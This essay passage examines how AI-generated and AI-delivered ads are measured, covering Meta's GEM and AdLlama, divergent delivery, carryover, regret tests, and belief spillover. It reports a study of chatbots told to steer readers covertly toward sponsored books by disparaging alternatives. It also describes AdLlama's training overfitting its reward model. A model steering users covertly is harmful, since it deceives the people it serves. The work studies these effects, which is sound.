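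The 31% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had to use a simpler click-prediction model than Meta's own. In a separate check, the simpler model's cost per purchase was 10% higher, but the main result was similar after adjusting for this. The experiment also shows the effect of one advertiser switching, which may differ from the effect of all of them switching. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time, but the company had no right to block publication over the results.

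Meta's recent figures are broader in scope and much harder to interpret. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, a post on Meta's engineering blog, credit GEM with an 18.9% improvement in conversions and a 12% improvement in click-through rate. GEM learns from people's behaviour across Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other services to predict which ads they will click on and which will lead them to convert. Despite its name, it does not write ads. Running such a large model for every ad would be too slow and expensive, so Meta uses it to improve the smaller models that choose ads in real time. Any gain from GEM therefore comes from better ad delivery.

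Nobody outside Meta can tell how large that gain is. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, notes that Meta's post gives no baseline or time period for the figures. The post also omits whether the figures come from randomized tests and how Meta averaged them across advertisers. Meta separately credits GEM with conversion gains of 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% on advertisers' own sites and apps, but only for "targeted users", a group the post does not define.

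Two weeks later, Meta announced that improvements to its ad ranking had produced 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). Meta attributed the gains to matching ads better to people's interests. If both figures cover the same ads, clicks became about 7% more likely to lead to a conversion.

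How much of that gain came from better targeting depends on what Meta compared. If it ran the old and new ranking systems side by side on the same ads, differences in the messages can't explain the gain. If it compared one period with another, the figures could also reflect better ads, lower prices or a different set of advertisers. Even a side-by-side test would count all conversions, rather than only those the ads caused (lift), unless it had holdout groups.

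### Gains from the message

AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model, is the best-documented attempt to improve messages with data on how people respond. It works inside a tool that takes an advertiser's own text and suggests variations. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained it:

1. They collected pairs of human-written texts that advertisers had tried in otherwise identical ads, with the same image, title and targeting settings. Each text had at least 2,000 views. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

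2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each text a score. The scores imply a probability that text A gets a higher click-through rate than text B, equal to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time.

3. They started the writing model from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to imitate a set of selected ads. The model rewrote ads, the reward model scored the results, and training made high-scoring rewrites more likely. The researchers subtracted points for long texts and for straying too far from the starting model.

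4. They had to choose when to stop. After a certain point the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, because the training was now rewarding the reward model's mistakes. The researchers chose an earlier version with the help of another reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings.

The test ran for ten weeks from February 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Meta randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be trivial or about twice the estimate.

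As with opens in Meta's email trial, a gain in clicks may bring many extra purchases or none, and the test had no holdout group. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases but found them too rare to give a reliable signal.

Advertisers could also choose up to five texts for an ad, and Meta's delivery system then favoured the ones that performed best. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations for about the same number of ads. This gave the system a better chance of finding a strong text and more scope to send different texts to different people. Some of the 6.7% gain may therefore come from better targeting.

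The training data have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues say they can attribute the difference in clicks between paired texts to the text because the ads were otherwise identical. But the tool that produced the data automatically favours texts that perform well, and Meta's system may have shown the two texts to different people. One text could have got more clicks than the other because it was shown to people who click on more ads. The researchers say the click-through rate summarizes how an ad interacts with the delivery system as well as with users. AdLlama may have learned partly to write texts that the delivery system shows to people who click on more ads.

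AdLlama had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and only one round of training on old data. The result is therefore weak evidence of what current models could do with repeated feedback from live ads. It also doesn't measure the gain over human writers, because the test compared two AI models.

Some later systems aim at outcomes closer to a sale, such as the Baidu model that Wang and colleagues trained on predicted conversions. *Interactor* (2026) presents a model that writes descriptions for search ads. In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million ad views, the model raised ad revenue by 0.74%, and human raters gave its texts the top grade more often. The company randomized each search page separately, which should have kept the mix of searchers equal between groups. But a platform's ad revenue can rise without any extra purchases, so this test does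 not measure lift either.

The delivery experiment's 31% and AdLlama's 6.7% cannot be compared directly, because the first measures extra customers per dollar and the second measures clicks per view. Each also depends on how weak the alternative was. Together, the results show that delivery alone can greatly improve an ad's performance, but there is still little evidence that better messages cause more purchases. Wording may matter more than placement in conversation, as it did in an experiment with a chatbot bookshop.

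### Divergent delivery

Advertisers usually compare messages with an A/B test. The platform randomly makes each person eligible for ad A or ad B, but its delivery system then selects which eligible people see their ad. Because it selects separately for each ad, the two ads can reach different kinds of people, as the shoe ad and the charity ad did. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. If the second ad wins, the landscaper can't tell whether its message worked better or whether the nature lovers who saw it would have responded well to either ad.

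Divergent delivery can even make the better message look less effective. Suppose a new message is 10% more effective on both types of people in the earlier example, with effects of 4.4 and 1.1. If the delivery system shows the old message to an audience that is 80% responsive and the new one to an audience that is 50% responsive, the average effect is 3.4 for the old message and 2.75 for the new one, so the better message appears about a fifth weaker.

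Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. They compared groups on 86 characteristics, of which 14 were ordinary facts such as sex, age group and number of friends, and 72 were numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarize each user. For each characteristic, they divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. Researchers often treat a result above 0.2 as a meaningful difference.

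| Groups compared | Number of tests | Share of differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad group and holdout group in Lift tests | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| Two ads in A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
| Two ads with matching settings, aimed at conversions | part of a set of 46,912 | 14.4% |
| Two ads with matching settings, aimed at awareness | 612 | 5.07% |
| Two ads with the strictest settings | 3 | 0% |

The Lift tests were balanced because Meta's system treats both groups alike until it swaps in the runner-up ad for the holdout group. The A/B tests were least balanced when campaigns aimed at conversions, because the system then does the most to match each ad to the people likely to respond to it. Those campaigns also matter most for a warning sign about sales.

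Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because an advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know how each will perform with the delivery it will actually get. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, likewise describe these tests as comparing both the ads and the way platforms deliver them. Comparing both at once helps the advertiser, but it makes the tests unsuitable for measuring a gain in persuasion.

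Even when every ad has its own holdout group, two ads can differ in lift because they reached different people. Burtch and colleagues checked each ad group against its own holdout group, which shows that each ad's lift is a fair estimate for the people that ad reached, but not that the ads reached similar people. Braun and Schwartz saw audiences differ in a Facebook test of 14 ads, 12 of them recruiting for the City of Detroit, in which every ad had its own holdout group. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers but 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. Similarly, when one ad is tested in two different years, both lift figures can be correct while the difference between them reflects a change in who saw the ad.

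Researchers disagree about whether an advertiser can avoid divergent delivery. Burtch and colleagues recommend optimizing both ads for reach, so the system shows them to as many people as possible. The two ads should also have the same audience, budget, bids, schedule and placements, and reach each person about once. Only three tests in the main sample came close to meeting these conditions. The researchers found 17 more from a two-year period and ran another with five images, and none of these showed clear signs of imbalance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments beneath a post affect people who see it, followed this advice.

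Braun and Schwartz are more pessimistic, arguing that advertisers cannot turn off the platform's matching of ads to people, and that groups that match on age and sex may still differ in ways nobody outside the platform can see. The 72 internal numbers remove much of this concern for the tests that Burtch and colleagues examined, but an outside advertiser sees only age and sex. Burtch and colleagues suggest distrusting any test in which a t-statistic for either exceeds 1.5, but they warn that passing this check does not guarantee balance.

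A reach campaign also measures a message's effect only on the audience it reaches, which may differ from the effect on the audience that conversion delivery selects. In the earlier example, the new message adds 0.9 purchases per 1,000 people when half the audience is responsive and 1.08 when 80% is. The gap could be far wider if the message worked mainly on a small group that only conversion delivery tends to find. A reach test would then miss most of the persuasion gain that occurs in normal use.

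### Crossing messages with delivery

The experiment that would settle the matter combines old and new messages with old and new delivery, and gives each combination a holdout group. In the running example, it would find these lifts per 1,000 people:

| | Old delivery | New delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Old messages | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| New messages | 3.4 | 4.48 |

The targeting gain is the difference across the top row, 0.9, and the persuasion gain is the difference down the left column, also 0.9. The bottom right figure is 0.18 higher than the top left figure plus both gains, and this excess is the interaction. The analyst can calculate all three without knowing which people are responsive.

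The split is valid only if the delivery system chooses people before it knows which message they will get. Otherwise each message would attract its own audience, as in an A/B test. The experiment could run as follows:

1. The platform randomly assigns each person to the old or the new delivery system.
2. That system decides whether the campaign should reach the person, using a score that does not depend on which message she would see. The score could be the average of its predictions for the old and new messages.
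3. If the system selects her, a random draw assigns her to the old message, the new message or the holdout group. She stays in that group for the whole test.
4. The analyst counts purchases by everyone selected, including people in the holdout groups, from the seller's own records.

With this design, the old and new messages can share one holdout group under each delivery system, because they have the same audience. The analyst can find the persuasion gain without a holdout group, by subtracting the purchase rate under the old message from the rate under the new one. Measuring the targeting gain requires holdout groups, because the new delivery system may select people who would buy more even without an ad.

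Wang and colleagues note that people respond less to an ad text after seeing it repeatedly. A new message could therefore outperform an old one because it is fresh, even if the method used to write it is no better. A fair test compares new texts written with the old method to new texts written with the new one, with the same product, price and number of views per person.

If 1% of people buy without an ad, detecting the persuasion gain of 0.9 with 80% power would take about 250,000 people for each message. Detecting the targeting gain would take about 440,000 in each of four groups, because the holdout groups add random error. The interaction is a fifth as large, and detecting it would take about 13 million people in each of the four ad groups. These ads are unusually effective. If all the effects were a tenth as large, measuring the persuasion gain would take about 80 times as many people,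 so a platform would need to pool results from many campaigns.

Wernerfelt and colleagues have already run the top row of this experiment on more than 70,000 campaigns at once, using the same ads under two delivery rules with a holdout group for each. This shows that Meta can run such experiments at the necessary scale. To complete the design, it would have to add a second set of messages and make the delivery system ignore the difference between the two sets. Braun and Schwartz point out that platforms have little reason to do this, because they and their advertisers lose money when an ad does not go to the people who suit it best.

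### When every person gets a different ad

A sceptic could object that separating persuasion from targeting assumes a message exists apart from the person who receives it. If a system writes a separate ad for each person, it can't improve targeting by showing the same message to a better audience.

Advertising is moving in that direction. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that advertisers using the tools supply only context and guidance. Baidu's model writes its text based partly on what the user has just searched for. Hutchinson reported that Meta says one of its ranking systems can predict who will respond to a new ad with little history. A change in the text could therefore change the audience almost at once.

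The experiment still works if it compares writing systems instead of fixed texts. The delivery system selects a person and a moment, and then a random draw decides whether the old or the new writing system writes the ad. The persuasion gain is the extra lift from the new writing system among the same people. This gain includes any benefit from tailoring the ad to each person. Measuring that benefit separately, as the tailoring premium, requires a further comparison with the best single message for everyone.

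The objection is stronger when one model chooses the person and the text together, because it might select someone for whom it can write an effective ad. Suppose lift is 2.5 with the old writing and delivery systems, 2.7 with only the new writing system, 2.4 with only the new delivery system, and 4.0 with both new systems. The persuasion gain is 0.2, the targeting gain is −0.1, and the interaction is 1.4. Almost all of the improvement comes from the interaction, and calling that part either persuasion or targeting would be arbitrary.

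A large interaction still matters because it means the system has become good at matching people with texts. It might be telling campers that a tent is light and parents that it is easy to put up, or it might be finding the worry that makes each person buy. These cases call for different responses, but the lift figures are the same in both. Advertisers cannot run the experiment themselves, because the random draw has to happen after the person is chosen and before the text is, and Meta controls both steps and the resulting data.

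## Whether the effect lasts and whether buyers stand by it

When lift alone cannot distinguish helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, it might help to measure how long the effect lasts after the ad stops and whether buyers still want the product once they have had time to think and know how the seller influenced them.

Marketers call the part of an ad's effect that continues after the ad stops running carryover. As a share of the original effect, it is

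carryover = extra purchases after the ad stops ÷ extra purchases while it ran

If an ad causes 8 extra purchases per 10,000 people while it runs and 2 more in the following month, its carryover for that month is 25%. Carryover is negative when the ad group buys less than the holdout group after the campaign.

### Four things that can follow a campaign

The table shows invented figures for a coffee seller whose campaign causes 8 extra purchases per 10,000 people. Each row assumes a different process after the campaign ends. Only the people in the habit row buy more than once.

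| What the campaign did | Extra purchases during it | Month 1 after | Month 2 after | Month 3 after | Extra people who have bought by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brought purchases forward | 8 | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Left a memory of the message | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Started a habit | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Led to two months of follow-up ads | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 14 |

When an ad only brings purchases forward, people who would have bought coffee next month buy it today. The ad group then buys less than the holdout group until the holdout group's total catches up, so the campaign adds no purchases overall. A test that ends with the campaign would still measure the full 8.

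A message keeps bringing in new customers while people remember it, but fewer each month as they forget. The usual model, ad stock, assumes the effect shrinks by a constant proportion each day.

If the campaign created a habit, the later purchases come from people who bought during the campaign and liked the coffee, or at least kept ordering it. The timing of these purchases depends on how quickly people finish a bag, and the number of extra customers stays at 8. Counting customers as well as purchases therefore helps distinguish habit from memory.

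Follow-up ads are the easiest cause of a lingering effect to miss. An ad that sends people to a shop's website also puts them on the shop's retargeting list, so the ad group may keep seeing more ads than the holdout group after the test campaign ends. The extra sales stop when those ads stop. To check, the tester can withhold follow-up ads from a random half of each group and see whether the lingering effect disappears in that half.

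Real campaigns mix these processes. A month with no net change in purchases could include 2 extra purchases prompted by memory of the ad, offset by the loss of 2 others that the ad had brought forward to an earlier month.

### Carryover before AI-written ads

The best historical baseline is Johnson and colleagues' 2017 study of 432 holdout tests on Google's display network, which places ads on about two million websites. The tests involved 431 advertisers in the summer of 2015 and averaged 20 days and 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions by 8%.

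To measure carryover, the researchers followed 89 of the campaigns for four weeks after they ended. They tracked site visits because the effects on conversions were too hard to measure. They left out campaigns with no clear effect while running, since carryover as a percentage of a near-zero effect is meaningless.

After four weeks, the average carryover in visits was 16.4%, but the median was 2.9%. For the number of different visitors, the average was 6.2% and the median was zero. If these campaigns also ran for about 20 days, the average daily effect on visits was roughly an eighth as large after a campaign as during it.

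Results varied widely between campaigns. A tenth of them had a carryover in visits below −47%, and another tenth had one above 97%. Extra visits kept accumulating after 58% of the campaigns and shrank after 32%, as they would if the ads had led people to visit sooner than they otherwise would have. In one campaign, the number of extra visits grew by about another 20% in four weeks, while the number of extra visitors fell by about 10%. Some of its visitors would probably have come later anyway, while others kept returning.

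Even among campaigns where visits kept accumulating, the ad stock model fitted better than a straight line in only about half. In those, the effect faded fast, with 90% of the carryover arriving within about 9 to 13 days. The effects of television ads may last longer. Johnson and colleagues cite older experiments in which successful year-long television campaigns produced about as much extra effect in the two years after they ended as while they ran.

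These figures are an imperfect baseline for purchases. A 10% lift in visits typically came with only about a 5% lift in conversions. Google identified users by cookies, so it lost track of anyone who deleted them, which makes carryover look smaller than it was. Some advertisers may also have run follow-up campaigns, which could raise or lower the estimates.

The baseline is also too imprecise to detect a moderate change. The average carryover of 16.4% has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so an equally large set of new campaigns would need to average about 39% to have an 80% chance of showing a significant rise. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), an ad experiment, gets more precision by assuming that later changes are proportional to the immediate ones and estimating the fraction that remains, but that single fraction cannot separate the effects of memory,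 habit and follow-up ads.

Four weeks may also be too short. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects companies' experience with long experiments, describes a multi-year test at the music service Pandora that varied the number of ads. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Listeners were still hearing the changed number of ads, so the growth shows slow adjustment to continuing exposure rather than carryover. Wernerfelt and colleagues looked at purchasing over six months, but their experiment tested delivery, not messages.

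### Why a lasting effect is ambiguous

Suppose an ad persuades two people to subscribe to a monthly coffee delivery. One likes the coffee and would choose it again. The other signed up for fear of losing a "final" discount and dislikes the coffee, but keeps putting off the phone call needed to cancel. A year later both are still paying, and they add the same amount to carryover.

A harmful effect can also be brief. A well-timed message can lead someone to gamble away the rent in one night without causing any later bets. Measuring carryover can rule out that an ad only changed when people bought, and it shows the ad's total effect on purchases, but it can't show whether that effect was good for the buyer.

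A regret test measures whether buyers stand by their purchases, either by counting returns, refunds, cancellations and complaints or by asking buyers later whether they would make the same choice again. A disclosure test involves telling buyers how the seller influenced them and letting them choose again. The disclosure test comes closer to capturing buyers' considered interests, because it gives them a relevant fact they lacked.

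Regret is easy to underestimate because most buyers in an ad group would have bought anyway. Suppose 100 people per 10,000 buy in the holdout group and 10 of them return the product. In the ad group, 108 buy and 14 return it. The return rate rises only from 10% to 13%. But if the ad did not change the behaviour of the other 100 buyers, the return rate among the extra buyers is

(14 − 10) ÷ (108 − 100) = 50%

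Half of the people who bought only because of the ad sent the product back. A seller who looked at the overall return rate would see it rise slightly.

### Returns and ratings in seven retail experiments

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomized experiments at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer gave some customers or products an AI-assisted version of a service and left the others with its usual version. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments.

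| What the AI did | What the control group had | Change in sales | Change in share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no service was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Wrote marketing messages sent to phones | Messages written by staff | +1.6%, not significant | +3.0% |
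| Rewrote product titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant | −2.3%, not significant |

The final column of the last row gives the change in the share of products that sold at least once. The other two experiments measured different outcomes. An AI agent that helped sellers contest disputed payments raised their success rate by 15%, and live translation raised customers' satisfaction with support chats by 5.2%.

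The 16.3% gain mostly reflects having someone to answer questions. When the retailer compared the chatbot with human agents, sales were not significantly higher with the chatbot (3.7%), and about the same share of customers bought something. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products that had fewer than 50 words of text, but had no significant effect on other products. Both results suggest that customers bought more because they could find out what they wanted to know. Fang and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive wording.

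They then checked whether customers were unhappy with what they had bought. Returns over the following year did not rise significantly in any of the four experiments with data, and ratings did not get significantly worse. Return rates fell by 3.9% with AI-written descriptions and by 11.4% with AI-written marketing messages.

Those two falls are too large to come only from the extra buyers. The marketing messages increased the number of buyers by 3%, so even if none of the extra buyers had returned anything, the return rate would have fallen by only about 3%. Other customers must have returned less too, perhaps because they had a better idea of what they were ordering. This is good evidence that the AI helped ordinary buyers, but the fall in their returns could also hide a high return rate among the people it persuaded.

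The chatbot experiment is the best place to look for such a problem, because about 18% of the buyers who had used the chatbot were extra buyers. But only 3,076 people in that experiment bought anything, so a moderate rise in returns could have gone unnoticed. Returns are also a weak sign of regret for cheap goods. The average buyer in the product description experiment spent less than $12 and may not have bothered to return a purchase they regretted.

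The experiments also don't show how long the gains lasted. They ran from one day to two months. The researchers had no data on repeat purchases and could not rule out that customers bought sooner and then bought less. This matters most for the marketing messages, because their sales analysis covers a single day.

### Who gained most from the AI

Sales rose more among less experienced customers. Fang and colleagues divided customers at the median by how much they had spent in the previous month, how often they had logged in and how long they had been registered. The difference was clearest for past spending. Customers who had spent little bought significantly more with AI, while the gains among bigger spenders were smaller and not significant.

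Fang and colleagues suggest that newcomers have more trouble finding and judging products, so they benefit more from a good answer or a better search result. It is equally plausible that newcomers are more vulnerable to persuasion, because they know less about the shop's usual quality and prices and so have less reason to doubt a polished description.

The search experiment at least partly supports the first reading. The AI changed which products people found and had little scope to flatter or pressure anyone, yet less experienced customers gained more in this experiment too. For the chatbot and the marketing messages, either reading could be right. Return rates among the extra buyers, split by experience, would help to decide between them.

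The comparison also uses percentage gains, which can be higher for newcomers simply because they buy less to begin with. One extra purchase per 1,000 people is a 50% gain for a group that normally makes 2 and a 10% gain for one that makes 10.

### A chatbot bookshop

The clearest test of persuasion in conversation is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books participants saw to count as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others and no better matched to the reader.

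About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. In one, they used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the other four, they talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to steer people towards sponsored books. Two of them pushed strongly, one without disclosing it and the other with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The third was told to be subtle enough to avoid suspicion.

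After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book before disclosure | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
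| Strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Strong persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from the search page to a neutral chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. Telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so better matching of books to readers cannot explain that gain. The five models did not differ significantly.

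Only 22% of people under strong persuasion said they had seen any bias, although those who did usually identified the right books. Under subtle persuasion the figure was 15%, statistically indistinguishable from that for the search page. Making the chatbot subtle to avoid detection reduced its influence, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than they did with the neutral chatbot.

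The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes. They also warned readers about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more to disparage the alternatives. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. Outright false claims were rare.

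The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be as large as 15 points, or there could be none. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part a few weeks apart.

A fuller disclosure had a larger effect in a different setting. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 points with a label saying it was AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when they also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

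The two experiments do not contradict each other, because one concerned views on policy and the other concerned book choices. But a shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label learns only that someone paid for promotion, not that the chatbot was instructed to make the sponsored book look better than the others. A disclosure test that uses only the label may therefore understate how much of the influence depends on people not knowing about it. Telling people that a speaker wants to persuade them could instead lead to an overestimate, because they may discount sound arguments along with tricks.

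### What a five-point fall proves

Salvi and colleagues conclude from people's choices to keep their books or take cash that the chatbots had really convinced them. People whom a chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most who kept them made the same choice after the disclosure.

The fall of about five points looks larger when compared only with the number of people who had a book to give up. Under strong persuasion, about 152 of the 404 participants had kept their book, and 26 of them switched to cash after the disclosure. That is about one in six, compared with one in thirteen on the search page. Five people switched the other way. If all 26 had chosen sponsored books, and people kept sponsored books as often as other books, then about 28% of those who had kept a sponsored book changed their minds.

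But the persuasion may not have caused all of the switching. The figure for the neutral chatbot group also fell, by 3.2 points. The fall under strong persuasion was only 2 points larger, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people may have resented learning that some products were sponsored, whatever the chatbot had told them.

The stakes were also very low. In a pilot, almost everyone took $2 instead of the book, and in the main experiment most people preferred even $1 to the book they had just chosen. A chatbot meets little resistance when it changes such a weak preference. All the books came from readers' lists of the decade's best, so someone steered from one to another probably lost little and had little to regret.

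The decision also measured the wrong kind of regret. The chatbot mainly affected which book people chose, but the decision showed only whether they wanted that book more than a dollar. Someone who would have preferred a different novel could still reasonably keep the one she had. She also had to decide within minutes, before reading a page.

A buyer's satisfaction doesn't always show that the influence was harmless. If a chatbot convinces her that every other book is dull, she may still believe it after she learns that the chatbot had a sponsor. A disclosure that names the sponsored book but doesn't correct the chatbot's descriptions leaves the false impression in place.

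A better test would show people the same list again with accurate, neutral descriptions and let them choose afresh. A random half would also learn how the chatbot had influenced them, to separate the effect of disclosure from ordinary second thoughts. If the sponsored share fell from 61% to near the neutral chatbot's 27%, most of the influence would have depended on slanted descriptions or on people not knowing about the steering. The test would be more informative if it used a purchase people might regret, such as an insurance policy or an expensive course, and included follow-up questions after they had had time to use it.

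## Whether selling changes beliefs beyond the purchase

Sales content can leave people with a slanted view of rival products, and also with beliefs that outlast the purchase and affect unrelated decisions. Belief spillover is a change that sales content causes in what someone believes or values, beyond the decision to buy. It is more direct evidence than any sales figure of whether a commercial optimizer could sway people about medicine or politics. Companies have little reason to look for it, because a changed belief appears in their accounts only if it leads to a sale.

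### Four distances from the sale

Suppose a company sells magnesium tablets as a sleep aid. Its ads could change beliefs at four distances from the sale:

- **Opinion of the brand:** "This company makes good tablets."
- **Factual beliefs about the product type:** "Magnesium cures insomnia."
- **Beliefs about oneself:** "I'm a bad sleeper and can't sleep well without help."
- **Views on public questions:** "The government should stop regulating supplements."

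A better opinion of the brand is not a sign of danger, because most advertising openly aims for it, people expect it, and anyone who tries the tablets can revise it. The other three kinds of belief matter because they affect decisions that don't involve the seller. Someone who thinks magnesium cures insomnia may not ask a doctor about her breathing at night. Someone who starts to see herself as a bad sleeper may lie awake worrying, and may be an easier target for the next company. A person's views on regulation can affect how she votes.

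Spillover can also help people. An ad for smoke alarms may teach them that a fire at night can kill them before they wake. For factual beliefs, a tester should therefore check whether people's answers became more or less accurate. Beliefs about oneself and views on public questions often have no correct answer, so the best available check is a disclosure test applied to the belief or view instead of the purchase.

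### How a sales message could change other beliefs

The simplest way for a seller to change beliefs beyond the purchase is to make a general claim in an ad. If a seller of magnesium tablets claims that most adults lack magnesium, anyone who sees the ad may believe it, including the great majority who never buy the tablets.

Buyers may also adjust their views to fit what they have bought, which non-buyers cannot do. Someone who has paid $30 for magnesium has a motive to believe it works, even if the ad didn't contain any claims about insomnia.

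An optimizer adds a third possibility, because changing a belief may be the most effective way to sell. Suppose that 1,000 people in an audience of 10,000 think they sleep badly. If 5% of them and 0.5% of the other 9,000 buy sleeping tablets, that makes 95 sales. A clearer description of the tablets that raises the 5% to 6% brings 10 more sales. A message that convinces another 300 people that they sleep badly brings about 14 more, if they then buy at the 5% rate. The optimizer will favour the second message. About 285 of those 300 people buy nothing, so the sales data don't show that the message changed their beliefs.

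### How much choosing changes what people think

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how buyers' preferences shift after they choose, an effect called choice-induced preference change. In the classic experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

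Izuma and Murayama (2013) warned in a review of the method, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, that this result can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone rates Greece and Portugal 6 out of 10 each as holiday destinations and then picks Greece. Ratings are rough, so her choice suggests that she liked Greece slightly more all along. That earlier preference would also tend to put Greece ahead when she rates the two again.

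Later experiments corrected for this flaw. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants, and still found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49). The change may also last. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later.

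The effect of choosing on later preferences disappeared in a strict test with real money. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) asked people to choose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. The alternative was assigned at random, so chance determined whether people took the target or turned it down. They then chose between the target and a third lottery, and repeated both steps for a total of eight targets. Among the 586 people who always took the plainly better lottery at first, those who had taken the targets chose them over the third lottery an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had turned them down.

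These findings are compatible. The effect is usually explained as people changing their preferences to ease the discomfort of a hard choice, but the opening choices between lotteries were easy and involved no trade-off. Lotteries with stated odds also leave less room for preferences to change than holidays do, and most purchases are more like holidays.

*How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?* (Hajdu and Krusper, 2024) tested factual beliefs rather than liking, by asking people to estimate how likely each of two investment portfolios was to pay out. Some participants chose a portfolio and others were given one. Choosing widened the gap between the estimates for the owned portfolio and the other one by 5.1 percentage points. Almost all of this came from lower estimates for the rejected portfolio, and the effect disappeared when people had to state their estimates before choosing. A seller who disparages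 the alternatives, as the bookshop chatbots did, may therefore strengthen an effect that choosing already has.

*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) found that people reacted more strongly to news about goods they owned, becoming more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Owners therefore don't always defend what they have. A buyer whose magnesium tablets don't work may turn against them faster than someone who only hears that they don't work.

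The theory behind much of this research, cognitive dissonance, holds that people change their attitudes to fit what they have freely done. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, some with more choice about it than others. The amount of choice made no significant difference to their attitudes afterwards. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses the possibility that the experiment did not make the choice feel free enough.

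People who wrote an essay against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. If the same is true of customers, sellers may change more minds by getting people to argue for a product than by getting them to buy it. Customers might make such arguments in a review or in reply to a chatbot's questions.

Choosing a product probably makes people think somewhat better of it and somewhat worse of its rivals. Such opinions about products are the beliefs that matter least in judging whether commercial persuasion is becoming dangerous. None of these experiments tested whether choosing a product changes what people believe about themselves or about public issues.

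### When owning a product changed votes

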